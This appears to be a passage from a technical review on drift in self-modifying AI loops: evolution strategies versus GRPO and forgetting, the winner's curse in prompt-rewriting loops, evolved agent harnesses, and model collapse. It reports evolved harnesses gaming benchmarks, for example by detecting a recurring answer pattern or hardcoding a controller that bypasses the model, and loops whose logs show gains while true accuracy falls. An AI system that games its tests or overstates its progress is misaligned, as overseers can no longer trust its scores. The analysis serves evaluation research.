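In Hoy and colleagues' simplest model, where reward changes linearly with the weights, at most about 8 billionths of the squared movement in one step lies along the gradient. ES can still learn because useful movements add up over many steps while random ones partly cancel. In the best case, 100 steps move the model 0.075 along the gradient and typically only 0.0014 along any one untested direction, but there are about 4 billion untested directions, so together they still account for far more of the movement.

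The distance is proportional to √(T/N), where T is the number of steps and N is the number of copies. With 10,000 copies instead of 30, the same number of steps would move the weights about one eighteenth as far. No practical population would remove the effect, because making half of the squared movement useful would take about as many copies as there are weights.

A smaller step size also reduces drift, though the model then needs more steps to make the same progress. In the linear model with fixed σ, progress is proportional to α · T. If P is the required value of α · T, the squared distance becomes P² · d / (N · T). For a given amount of progress, a developer can therefore reduce drift by increasing the total number of evaluations, N · T, either with more copies per step or with more and smaller steps.

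The training reward gives developers little reason to use larger populations. Ba and colleagues trained models of three sizes on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, with populations of 8 to 64 copies. After 300 steps, the reward with 16 copies was only 0.005 lower than with 64 for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.003 lower for the one with 3 billion, but 0.035 lower for the one with 0.5 billion. A developer who chose the population by reward alone would pick 16 for the two larger models, and the formula predicts that their weights would then move twice as far as with 64.

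The number of steps involves a similar trade-off. When Hoy and colleagues trained a fresh model on each task, 300 steps gave better results than 100 on all four tasks, with the largest gain in chemistry, from 68.1% to 76.5%. But when they trained one model on the tasks in sequence, 300 steps per task caused clear losses on earlier tasks, while 100 steps kept performance far more stable. By the formula, four rounds of 300 steps move the weights a distance of 300, compared with 173 for four rounds of 100.

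### What models forget under ES and GRPO

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues tested whether this movement damages earlier abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. On Countdown, ES peaked at 53.0% accuracy, close to GRPO's 56.4%. ES nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its earlier best. GRPO's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. A random walk of the weights that continues after learning has stopped would produce the pattern seen with ES.

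On most of the other combinations of model and task, ES scored within about four points of GRPO, but a small Llama model reached only 15.2% on Countdown with ES, compared with 37.6% with GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues measured forgetting over a sequence of tasks, which is closer to what an evolutionary loop does. One of their tests was MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, on which the model scored 77.5% before training on the sequence. The table also shows how well the models still performed on Countdown, the first task in the sequence. The Qwen figures for Countdown are averages over three random seeds, and the Llama figures come from one seed.

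| Last task trained | MMLU, Qwen (ES / GRPO) | Countdown, Qwen (ES / GRPO) | Countdown, Llama (ES / GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 77.0% / 77.0% | 74.5% / 69.2% | 37.4% / 37.8% |
| Math | 76.2% / 77.5% | 75.4% / 70.3% | 34.9% / 40.8% |
| Chemistry | 74.6% / 78.0% | 72.7% / 70.7% | 29.3% / 40.4% |
| BoolQ | 73.8% / 78.3% | 64.9% / 70.5% | 20.3% / 40.3% |

The Llama model lost almost half of its Countdown accuracy under ES and none under GRPO. Qwen's final ES average is less certain, because its standard deviation across seeds is 8.8 points. The fall in MMLU is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, since 14,042 questions give a sampling error of only about 0.35 points. However, Hoy and colleagues do not report how much it varied across seeds. On IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, ES instead did better than GRPO, gaining 2.2 points while GRPO lost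 1.3. This reversal is weak evidence, because the sampling error with 541 prompts is about 1.7 points.

Accuracy can stay the same while responses change, so Hoy and colleagues also measured KL divergence. They compared the model's responses before and after each round of training, both on the task it had just trained on and on the other three. Dividing the average off-task divergence by the on-task divergence gives a ratio near 0 if responses changed only on the trained task, and near 1 if they changed just as much on the others. The ratio was 0.533 ± 0.407 for ES and 0.228 ± 0.108 for GRPO (mean ± standard deviation over three seeds). The ES average is 2.3 times as high, but the spread is too wide for these ratios alone to establish a difference.

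In one round, math training with ES shifted the model's chemistry responses by a median of 0.313 nats (range 0.272 to 1.276 across seeds), while the same round with GRPO shifted them by 0.010 nats (range 0 to 0.019). ES changed the chemistry responses more than the math responses it was training, which shifted by 0.080 nats. Part of the difference between the methods may reflect how much each learned, since ES gained more in math during that round and used 3.7 times as much computation per task. GRPO also produced a large shift in one seed, where chemistry training changed the BoolQ responses by 4.4 nats.

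A penalty on KL divergence can't be the whole reason GRPO caused less forgetting. Abdi and colleagues used a small penalty in their GRPO runs, but Hoy and colleagues used none and still found GRPO more stable.

### The case that ES does little damage

Qiu and colleagues had reached a conclusion more favourable to ES. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers and measured its KL divergence from the original model over four runs per setting. ES averaged 0.27 nats with a small step size and 0.81 with a larger one, while GRPO averaged between 0.86 and 1.59. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO also sometimes earned a high reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, which ES did not do.

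These results conflict less than they seem to. Qiu and colleagues measured divergence on held-out prompts from the training task. When Hoy and colleagues did the same for Countdown, they also found less divergence with ES (0.21 nats) than with GRPO (0.38 nats). The disadvantage of ES appeared on tasks outside the current round of training, which Qiu and colleagues did not measure.

Ba and colleagues, writing in August 2026, make a stronger case for ES. They trained four models on larger sets of math problems and counted how often at least one of K sampled answers was correct, a measure known as Pass@K. A high Pass@32 means that the model can still find a right answer within 32 attempts, even if its first attempt often fails. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the averages over six tasks were:

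| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| After GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| After ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO improved the model's first answer more than ES did, but it narrowed the range of problems the model could solve with repeated attempts, while ES widened it. In the three models trained on GSM8K, average Pass@32 on tasks outside the training set rose under ES and fell under GRPO, even though ES moved the weights about 40 times as far.

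Ba and colleagues suggest that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to 200 examples rather than a general loss of ability, and note that the evidence for forgetting came from one model, one training task and one earlier task. The objection is fair, but it applies less well to Hoy and colleagues, who found losses in two model families, though they also used 200 examples per task. The studies also tested ES differently. Ba and colleagues tested models after training on one dataset, and warn that ES may preserve abilities unevenly when a model adapts repeatedly, as it does in an evolutionary loop.

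Pass@32 can also miss drift, since it counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 answers is right. For the 7-billion-weight model, ES lowered first-answer accuracy on four of the five held-out tasks, though by no more than 1.1 points. A safety test would often need to fail a model if any of the 32 answers is harmful, because one may be enough to cause damage. The benchmarks in this dispute cover knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so a model's refusal rate could drift without changing any of these scores.

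### Why distance in weights is not distance in behaviour

A small change to one set of weights can alter every response, while a large change to another set may alter none. For small changes, Ba and colleagues give a formula that connects the two distances. With suitably chosen directions in weight space, it reads

KL divergence ≈ ½ · Σ F_j · δ_j²

where δ_j is the movement along direction j and F_j, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the responses to a given prompt are to that direction. Suppose one direction has a sensitivity of 100 and another has 0.0001. Moving 0.1 along the first gives a divergence of 0.5 nats. Moving 10 along the second, a hundred times as far, gives only 0.005 nats.

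This explains how ES can move the weights so far and still perform well. The ES and GRPO solutions lie in almost perpendicular directions from the original model, but when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of final weights in different proportions, they found no large drop in accuracy on the four training tasks in any of the mixtures. Ba and colleagues tested the same idea by undoing every weight change of 0.0015 or less. This removed between 78% and 93% of the changes, and performance on the training task stayed broadly stable.

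Neither test shows that the extra movement is harmless, because both measured the result on tasks the model had trained on. The two ends of Hoy and colleagues' path differ by 4.5 points on MMLU. A direction can have near-zero sensitivity for Countdown prompts but high sensitivity for history questions or harmful requests.

For a random walk, the average of δ_j² is α²T/N in every direction, so the expected divergence on any fixed prompt is

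½ · (α²T/N) · Σ F_j.

As long as the changes are small enough for the approximation to hold, behaviour on unrelated prompts should therefore drift in proportion to the number of steps. Hoy and colleagues' measurements roughly fit this. Before their ES model had trained on BoolQ, its responses to BoolQ prompts had diverged from the original model's by 0.13 nats after 100 steps, 0.36 after 200 and 0.55 after 300. Some of this divergence may come from learning the other tasks, since ES also improved accuracy on tasks it had not yet trained on.

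GRPO's advantage comes from moving the weights a much shorter distance. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights the same distance in each method's direction, MMLU and IFEval scores fell faster in GRPO's direction than in ES's or a random one.

Abdi and colleagues also blame the fact that ES changes almost every weight, while GRPO barely changes about 95% of them. The number of weights changed may not matter in itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced the unchanged weights in their own reinforcement learning runs to a low-precision number format, which rounds very small updates away. With a more precise format, nearly all the weights changed and the model performed just as well.

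### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. SEAL uses supervised fine-tuning on data it writes itself. In a small experiment, they trained a network on images of digits and clothes, then only on telling odd digits from even ones. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothes. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a curve relating it to forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

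| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original to new model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, new to original model | 0.93 |
| Three measures of weight change | 0.34 to 0.58 |

In language models, the first measure had an R² of 0.71, a weaker but still substantial fit. Developers can compute this measure without data from every earlier task, which makes it practical.

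Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses and only reweights them, much as repeated selection does. They prove that, under idealized conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, of all the behaviours that score best, it reaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. To test this, they also worked out by hand which correct answers to the digit task would move the network least. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

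Abdi and colleagues found that under ES, KL divergence rose over the run while HellaSwag accuracy fell. Under GRPO, accuracy stayed stable over a wider range of KL values, and they found no association between the two. They conclude that KL divergence is a less reliable indicator of forgetting in comparisons of ES with GRPO.

Their GRPO runs showed little forgetting, so the missing correlation is not strong evidence by itself. The correlation under ES is also weak evidence, because anything that grows steadily with the number of steps would correlate with the decline. The stronger evidence is that similar KL values accompanied forgetting under ES but not under GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test ES, and their rule may transfer poorly to it because KL divergence on the new task does not measure weight changes in directions that the task does not test. An idealized gradient method does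 not change the weights in those directions, while ES changes them in all of them. A limit on new-task KL that works for GRPO could therefore be too loose for ES.

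## How noisy scores and reused tests let harmful changes through

Randomness also enters an evolutionary loop through its tests. If an agent solves 60% of programming tasks in the long run, its score on a sample of 16 will typically be off by about 12 points. When a loop scores several candidates on so few tasks and keeps the best, it tends to keep one whose score was too high. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

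*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models this step and measures it in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions.

### Luck and merit in a winning score

In their model, a candidate's measured gain over its parent has three parts:

measured gain of candidate k = Δ_k + c + η_k

- Δ_k is the true change in accuracy. It varies between candidates with standard deviation s.
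- c is an error that all candidates share, because the loop compares them with the same parent on the same items. If the parent happened to do badly on these items, every candidate looks good.
- η_k is the candidate's own luck. Its variance is v/n, where n is the number of test items and v is half the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates' results.

If two candidates disagree on one item in ten and each wins half of the disagreements, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.10 per item, so v is 0.05.

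The shared error cancels when candidates compete with each other. The remaining variance is s² + v/n. With normally distributed gains, the best of K candidates scores κ_K standard deviations above the average candidate, where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. On average, therefore,

apparent lead = κ_K · √(s² + v/n)

true lead = h² · apparent lead, where h² = s² / (s² + v/n).

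The second line is the breeder's equation, R = h²S. A farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk can measure S, the amount by which their average yield exceeds the herd's. Some of that lead comes from good pasture, which calves do not inherit, so the next generation improves by R, which is only a fraction h² of S. In a loop, some of the selected systems' lead comes from luck on the test, which also does not carry over to the next generation.

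Suppose four candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points (s = 0.02) and v = 0.05. With 16 items, v/n is 0.0031 and s² is 0.0004, so h² is 0.11.

| Test items | Standard deviation of luck | Apparent lead over average candidate | h² | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points | 0.11 | 0.7 points |
| 64 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points | 0.34 | 1.2 points |
| 256 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points | 0.67 | 1.7 points |

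A perfect test would give a true lead of 2.1 points. The small test gives a true lead only a third as large and makes it look almost nine times as large as it is.

Proposing more candidates does not fix this. Testing 16 candidates on 16 items each takes 256 runs, the same as testing four candidates on 64 items each. The true lead is 1.2 points either way, but the apparent lead is 10.5 points with 16 candidates and 3.5 with four.

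### Gains in the log, losses in fact

These leads are relative to the average candidate, which may be worse than the parent. If the average rewrite in the example is 5 points worse than its parent, the winner on 16 items looks 1.1 points better than the parent but is actually 4.3 points worse. On 256 items, the winner would typically look 2.5 points worse, so the loop would usually keep the parent.

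The bias is larger among the changes that a loop accepts. Hu and Tang consider a single rewrite that lowers accuracy by e, tested with noise whose standard deviation is also e. The rewrite has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, the measured change in accuracy exceeds the true one by 1.53e on average, so the log records a gain of about half of e instead of a loss of e.

A loop can repeat this mistake indefinitely. Suppose that every rewrite is equally harmful, with a true effect of μ < 0, and that the loop accepts the best one whenever its measured gain is positive. Hu and Tang call this greedy acceptance. If p is the probability of accepting a rewrite in a given generation, then

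expected change in true performance per generation = −p · |μ|,

even though every accepted change enters the log as a gain.

For example, suppose every rewrite lowers the true score by 2 points and the shared error is as large as each candidate's own random error, which is close to what Hu and Tang observed. With four rewrites and 16 items per generation, the loop accepts a rewrite in about 71% of generations. Over ten generations, it accepts about seven, which show an average gain of about 7 points each in the log but together lower the true score by about 14 points. With 256 items, the loop accepts a rewrite in about 37% of generations, and the true score falls by about 7 points over ten generations.

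Population geneticists know a similar process. In small populations, slightly harmful mutations can spread because chance outweighs selection.

The result assumes that the loop draws fresh test items in every generation and that the rewrites and the noise do not change over time. Fresh items would also let an attentive developer notice the decline, because the loop has to score the parent again in each generation. The parents' raw scores would trend downward even while every comparison between child and parent showed progress.

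### What reusing the items changes

Most loops use the same selection set throughout, so a parent that scores well by luck keeps its advantage. If a parent with a true accuracy of 60% scores 70% on that set, a child with a true accuracy of 65% will usually lose to it. Testing both on fresh items would remove the parent's lucky advantage.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. A parent that scored high by luck is harder for its successors to beat, which keeps out both harmful and useful changes. But this happens only if the children don't benefit from the same luck. A rewrite that keeps most of the parent's wording may get the same items right by luck, and its score is then just as inflated. Hu and Tang could not predict from the model for fresh items which effect is larger, so they ran experiments.

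The experiment used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which started from one-sentence instructions such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four rewrites of the instruction. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. A held-out set of 600 questions measured true accuracy without influencing the loop.

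In one group of runs, every rewrite was scored on the held-out questions. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on their parent, depending on the model and task, and rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average. These figures changed little when a larger model wrote the instructions.

For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses and design before the first run. They ran each of four model-task combinations eight times per test size, with greedy acceptance and a reused selection set. They showed the model failures from separate questions, so the number of selection items affected only the scoring. In the table, overstatement is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

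| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Overstatement, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The reduction in overstatement was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The larger selection set clearly improved the instructions themselves only on TREC.

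Many harmful changes got through at both test sizes. With 16 items, 19 of the 69 accepted changes lowered held-out accuracy, 13 of them by at least 1.8 points. With 256 items, 49 of the 150 accepted changes lowered it, 17 of them by that much. The larger test therefore helped mainly by reducing the share of serious losses. Some of the smaller losses may not be real, since the held-out set has an error of 1.5 to 2 points.

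The evidence on lock-in is mixed. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted in the first generation, before any reuse, were too high by an average of 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. For changes accepted later, against a parent that had itself won on the same items, the measured gains were too high by only 5.2 points, while the fresh-item model predicts 9.7. A parent with a luckily high score would produce this pattern, because later changes have to beat that score. The surviving instruction's score still became more inflated, from about 7.6 points too high in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten.

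It is less clear whether lock-in blocks real improvements. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, almost no late candidate beat its parent on the selection set, though 14% scored up to 1.8 points higher than their parents on the held-out set. Those differences are within the held-out set's error, so they may not be real improvements. Drawing new selection items in every generation did not raise the final gain in the one combination they tried, but they ran it only three times.

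None of the four combinations showed the steady decline that the theorem allows. The closest was Banking77 with 16 items, where the selection score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, well within the error. An earlier exploratory run had shown a larger loss there, but that loss did not replicate. The selection score could therefore rise without any real improvement.

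### Strong starting points and other optimizers

One-sentence instructions are easy to improve, but a mature loop has already made those easy gains, so Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and an instruction that an earlier run had already improved. In the four planned runs per task, the reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points.

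The same bias appeared in GEPA, a widely used program that evolves instructions by having a model reflect on failures. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and by 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's instructions were still about as good with the small test as with a larger one. A smaller test allows more search on the same computing budget, and in longer runs the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256. MIPROv2, which chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, benefited from the larger test, gaining 11.4 points on TREC instead of 5.8.

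Hu and Tang used the loop's own item-by-item results to estimate h² and shrank each winner's lead accordingly. This removed most of the bias on average but left errors of up to 8.5 points for particular combinations. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used worked better. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth of the resources that the search required, but the remaining error is still about as large as the typical gain. Stricter acceptance rules did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

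*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions a reader might ask about a benchmark result. The first is which candidate scored highest on the items used in the search. The second is how well the whole procedure would do if someone ran it again and used its output on new tasks. Without a search, the two answers are the same. Once benchmark items guide the search, the winning score gives the answer only to the first question, and readers usually want the answer to the second.

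Xu, Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two. It uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure their performance. In their main experiments, though, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 1.1 times the weight, so the estimate is close to the average of the shortlist. They acknowledge that this can differ from the performance of the one candidate that a developer would deploy.

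### Do evolved harnesses work on new tasks?

Hu and Tang tested only short instructions on questions with fixed answers. Agent harnesses create more opportunities for error, because a proposer can change tools and control code as well as prompts, and because test sets are often small when agents are expensive to run.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier studies often searched for a harness and reported its final score on the same benchmark. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 for testing. They then ran Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a loop in which an agent reads records of past attempts and rewrites the harness.

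Held-out accuracy changed by +1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0 for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 63.2% before and after. With 34 tasks, each task accounts for 2.9 points, so the result doesn't rule out a real gain of a few points. Choosing the final harness on only 10 tasks also risks the winner's curse, where the top-scoring candidate owes part of its score to luck.

Wang and colleagues also compared harness evolution with trying each task several times. When unit tests were available to pick out a successful attempt, five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks, while harness evolution with the same number of attempts solved 79.0%. Without unit tests, the loop had no score to filter out harmful edits and used the last harness it had produced, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

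Adapting the harness produced large improvements in long games, including an increase from 43.3 to 77.5 on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 4.8. On that benchmark, the agent adapted its harness to each game separately and was credited with its best score on that same game. This shows that changing a harness can help a great deal, but it is not evidence that the changes carry over to new tasks.

Later studies do report held-out gains. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evolves a population of harnesses and merges those that solve different tasks. On 41 held-out tasks from the benchmark TerminalWorld, the evolved harness solved 28 (68.3%), and Claude Code, a commercial coding agent running the same model, solved 27 (65.9%). A standard test for paired results gives p = 1.0 for this difference, and Zhang and colleagues call the margin suggestive rather than statistically decisive. The original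 harness had solved 25 of the held-out tasks, so evolution added three, while the score on the training tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%.

DarwinX has much stronger evidence from WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of tasks in ten web applications. The harness solved 43.5% of 1,260 unseen tasks before evolution and 93.0% after evolving on 300 synthetic tasks. This difference is too large to be explained by chance. However, the synthetic tasks came from descriptions of the same ten applications, and the starting harness was a coding agent new to browsing. An existing browser harness with the same model solved 86.1%.

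In *Harness Compass* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues evolved a harness on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. Held-out accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, a gain of about 40 tasks, compared with 54.7% for AHE. Their method rejects edits that refer to particular tasks. At one intermediate step, adding the agent's own feedback about its harness raised the search score from 62% to 66% but lowered held-out accuracy from 58.4% to 55.8%. A later step, which merged edits more selectively, raised held-out accuracy again.

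Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, drew tasks from five benchmarks at once, with new tasks in every round. Average held-out accuracy rose by 5.3 points for GLM-5.3 and 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and the harness evolved by GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting point. Xu's loop accepts any update that runs correctly and stays within a size limit. Because it does not rank candidates by score, it avoids the winner's curse, but it also has no filter against harmful edits.

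These studies show that harness evolution sometimes transfers. The well-supported gains on held-out tasks are mostly between 5 and 9 points, apart from WebArena-Infinity, and weaker models may gain nothing.

### When held-out tasks share the benchmark's shortcuts

A held-out test prevents a loop from memorizing the answers to particular test tasks, but it doesn't help if the search tasks and the held-out tasks contain the same shortcut.

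Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked inside evolved harnesses to find out where their gains came from. For each one, they built two comparison versions. The first is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for instance ten attempts and a majority vote. The second is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled. If S is the score on the search tasks, the gain splits into three parts:

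overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)

extra computation = S(original with matched computation) − S(original)

remainder = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(original with matched computation)

They applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method, and 21 had a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. At most the remaining 32% was improvement that could generalize, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

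LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, shows how a held-out score can mislead. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option is a statement that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and that option was always the right answer. All three evolution methods produced harnesses that exploited this pattern, one with code that looked for the sentence and the others with written instructions to choose it.

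The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions. With one evolved harness, a very small model correctly answered all 53, but only 22 of the 71 where this shortcut was unavailable. Its overall held-out accuracy was therefore about 60%.

ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, has a different weakness. One evolved harness for a small model grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and solved every task in the search set without calling the model. The code listed where 47 kinds of objects are usually found and included fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool something. Evolved harnesses also scored nearly 100% on the held-out tasks, including types deliberately left out of the search set. Ding and colleagues suggest that the strong model that wrote the harnesses was already familiar with this well-known benchmark.

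Whether all of this counts as overfitting depends on what the developer wants. Some of what the code relies on, such as fridges cooling things, is also true in real kitchens, and a company that needs only a controller for this simulator may be happy with 503 lines of ordinary code. But the controller relies on fixed phrases in the task descriptions, so a small change in wording could break it. The agent also no longer uses the model whose behaviour the developers tested, which is a large drift from the reference despite the excellent held-out score.

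A common safeguard is to choose the final harness using separate validation tasks. This raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other 6. In 14 of the 16, the held-out gain was still smaller than the gain on the search tasks. Validation tasks from the same benchmark reward the same shortcuts, and a small validation set adds its own noise.

The attribution method has no separate category for gains due to luck. On SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues attributed none of the gains of two Qwen models to overfitting or extra computation, so the whole gain counted as possible real improvement. But both evolved harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The winner's curse may partly explain this, because the loop had picked each harness for its high score on the same search tasks that were used for the attribution.

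## What happens when a model trains on its own output

A loop can lose behaviours by chance even if its scores aren't noisy. If it retrains a model on the model's own text, every sample of that text leaves out some of the model's behaviours, and the next model isn't trained on them.

### Words that vanish by chance

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) analyzes training on a model's own output using n-gram models, a very simple kind of language model. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, by counting which words followed them in a collection of texts (the corpus). Each generation fits a model to the corpus, then replaces a fraction α of the corpus with text from that model. The next generation starts from the resulting corpus.

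In the simplest case the model ignores context and draws each word at its current frequency. If a word has frequency μ_t and the new batch contains M words, then

μ_{t+1} = (1 − α) · μ_t + α · K/M

where K is the number of times the word happens to turn up in the batch. On average K/M equals μ_t, so nothing pushes the word toward extinction or dominance. But each batch adds a random error with variance α² · μ_t(1 − μ_t)/M, and the errors accumulate. When α = 1, the process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, in which every generation draws its genes at random from the generation before. Words take the place of gene variants.

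A word with frequency μ has a (1 − μ)^M chance of being missing from a batch of M words. For a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and a batch of 1,000 words, this is 0.999^1000, or 37%. With full replacement the loss is permanent, because the model gives zero probability to words it has not seen. A word that survives faces the same risk in the next round. For batches of 1,000 words, the chances of loss are roughly as follows.

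| Word's starting frequency | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 97% | 98% |

This would barely change a broad measure of variety, such as the chance that two randomly drawn words differ. That chance falls on average by a fraction 1/M per round, for a total of about 1% after ten rounds.

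A larger batch protects a word of a given frequency, but not a word or phrase that occurs only once. The chance of losing a single occurrence is (1 − 1/M)^M, which is close to 37% for any large M. Many phrases in a text occur only once, so they are at risk even when their individual words are safe. Riis ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, with a model that uses three-word sequences and 120,000 words or punctuation marks per generation. Rare sequences disappeared, the model fell back on shorter contexts, and its prose became more generic.

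The same arithmetic applies to rare behaviours. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation in one of every 1,000 work sessions, and its developers train the next version on 1,000 fresh sessions. The training data then have a 37% chance of containing no example of the agent asking. A neural network would not necessarily lose the behaviour, since it can give some probability to behaviours missing from its latest training data. Riis does not claim that modern language models follow the n-gram equations.

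### Model collapse and the value of old data

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models collapse when they train recursively on generated data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for a bell curve. If you repeatedly fit a curve to n data points and replace them with n new points drawn from that curve, the curve's variance shrinks to zero with certainty, and its centre drifts away from the original.

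The variance tends to shrink even though each estimate of it is correct on average, because the errors multiply from round to round. If the variance is multiplied by 1.5 in one round and by 0.5 in the next, the average factor is 1, but the variance ends at 75% of where it started. With 200 points per round, the variance typically falls by about 0.5% per round, so it takes around 140 rounds to halve.

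Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse does not occur if the original data stay in the training set and each new batch joins them. For the bell curve, the expected variance then settles at a fixed share of the original:

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 200 points per round this share is 99.2%, and even with 10 points it is 84%. Accumulation works because each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so later errors have little effect on the fit. The first batch makes up half of the data when it is added, the second a third and the hundredth about 1%. However, the training set keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) instead trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and the models degraded slowly.

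Qiao and colleagues show that this protection fails if a biased filter decides which generated samples join the data. Their motivating example is a hospital that cannot pool patient records with other hospitals and judges synthetic records by their similarity to its own. They prove that when the filter always favours samples near one fixed target, the variance falls to zero even though the original data remain.

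Suppose the data vary along one dimension and the filter keeps the half of each batch closest to the average. That half has 14% of the batch's variance. If each new batch replaces the old data, the variance falls to 14% of the original after one round and 2% after two. If the data accumulate, it falls to 14% after ten rounds and 2% after about a hundred. Accumulation postpones the loss but doesn't prevent it, because the original data make up only 1% of the training set by the hundredth round. Including a fixed share of reference data in every round would keep pulling the model back toward that data.

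The proof assumes bell-shaped data and a starting point near the target. Under those assumptions, it is a reason for caution about any loop that keeps its old data but filters new data by a narrow standard.

### Eight models that learn from one pool

Unlike random loss, drift in real text loops can have a preferred direction. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, ran a loop with eight open models of 1 to 3 billion weights. In each generation, every model continued short prompts taken from human text, and the continuations formed a pool of 2,100 texts. Every model then trained on that pool, starting again from its original weights, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

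With equal shares of the pool, common function words such as "the", "of" and "it" fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words over five generations, and the texts often ended in chains of loosely related words. At least 94% of the four-word sequences in each model's output were distinct, so the models did not collapse into repetition. All eight models drifted in nearly the same direction, which chance alone would not produce.

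The cause was the sampling settings, which discouraged repetition by lowering the score of any word or word fragment already used in a text. This penalized function words most, because texts reuse them most. Each generation then trained on text with too few function words and generated its own text under the same penalty. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, the rate of function words started at 302 per 1,000 and rose, but the models began to repeat themselves, and by the fourth generation a filter was rejecting about half of their texts. A sampling setting can therefore determine the direction of drift even if it isn't meant as an objective.

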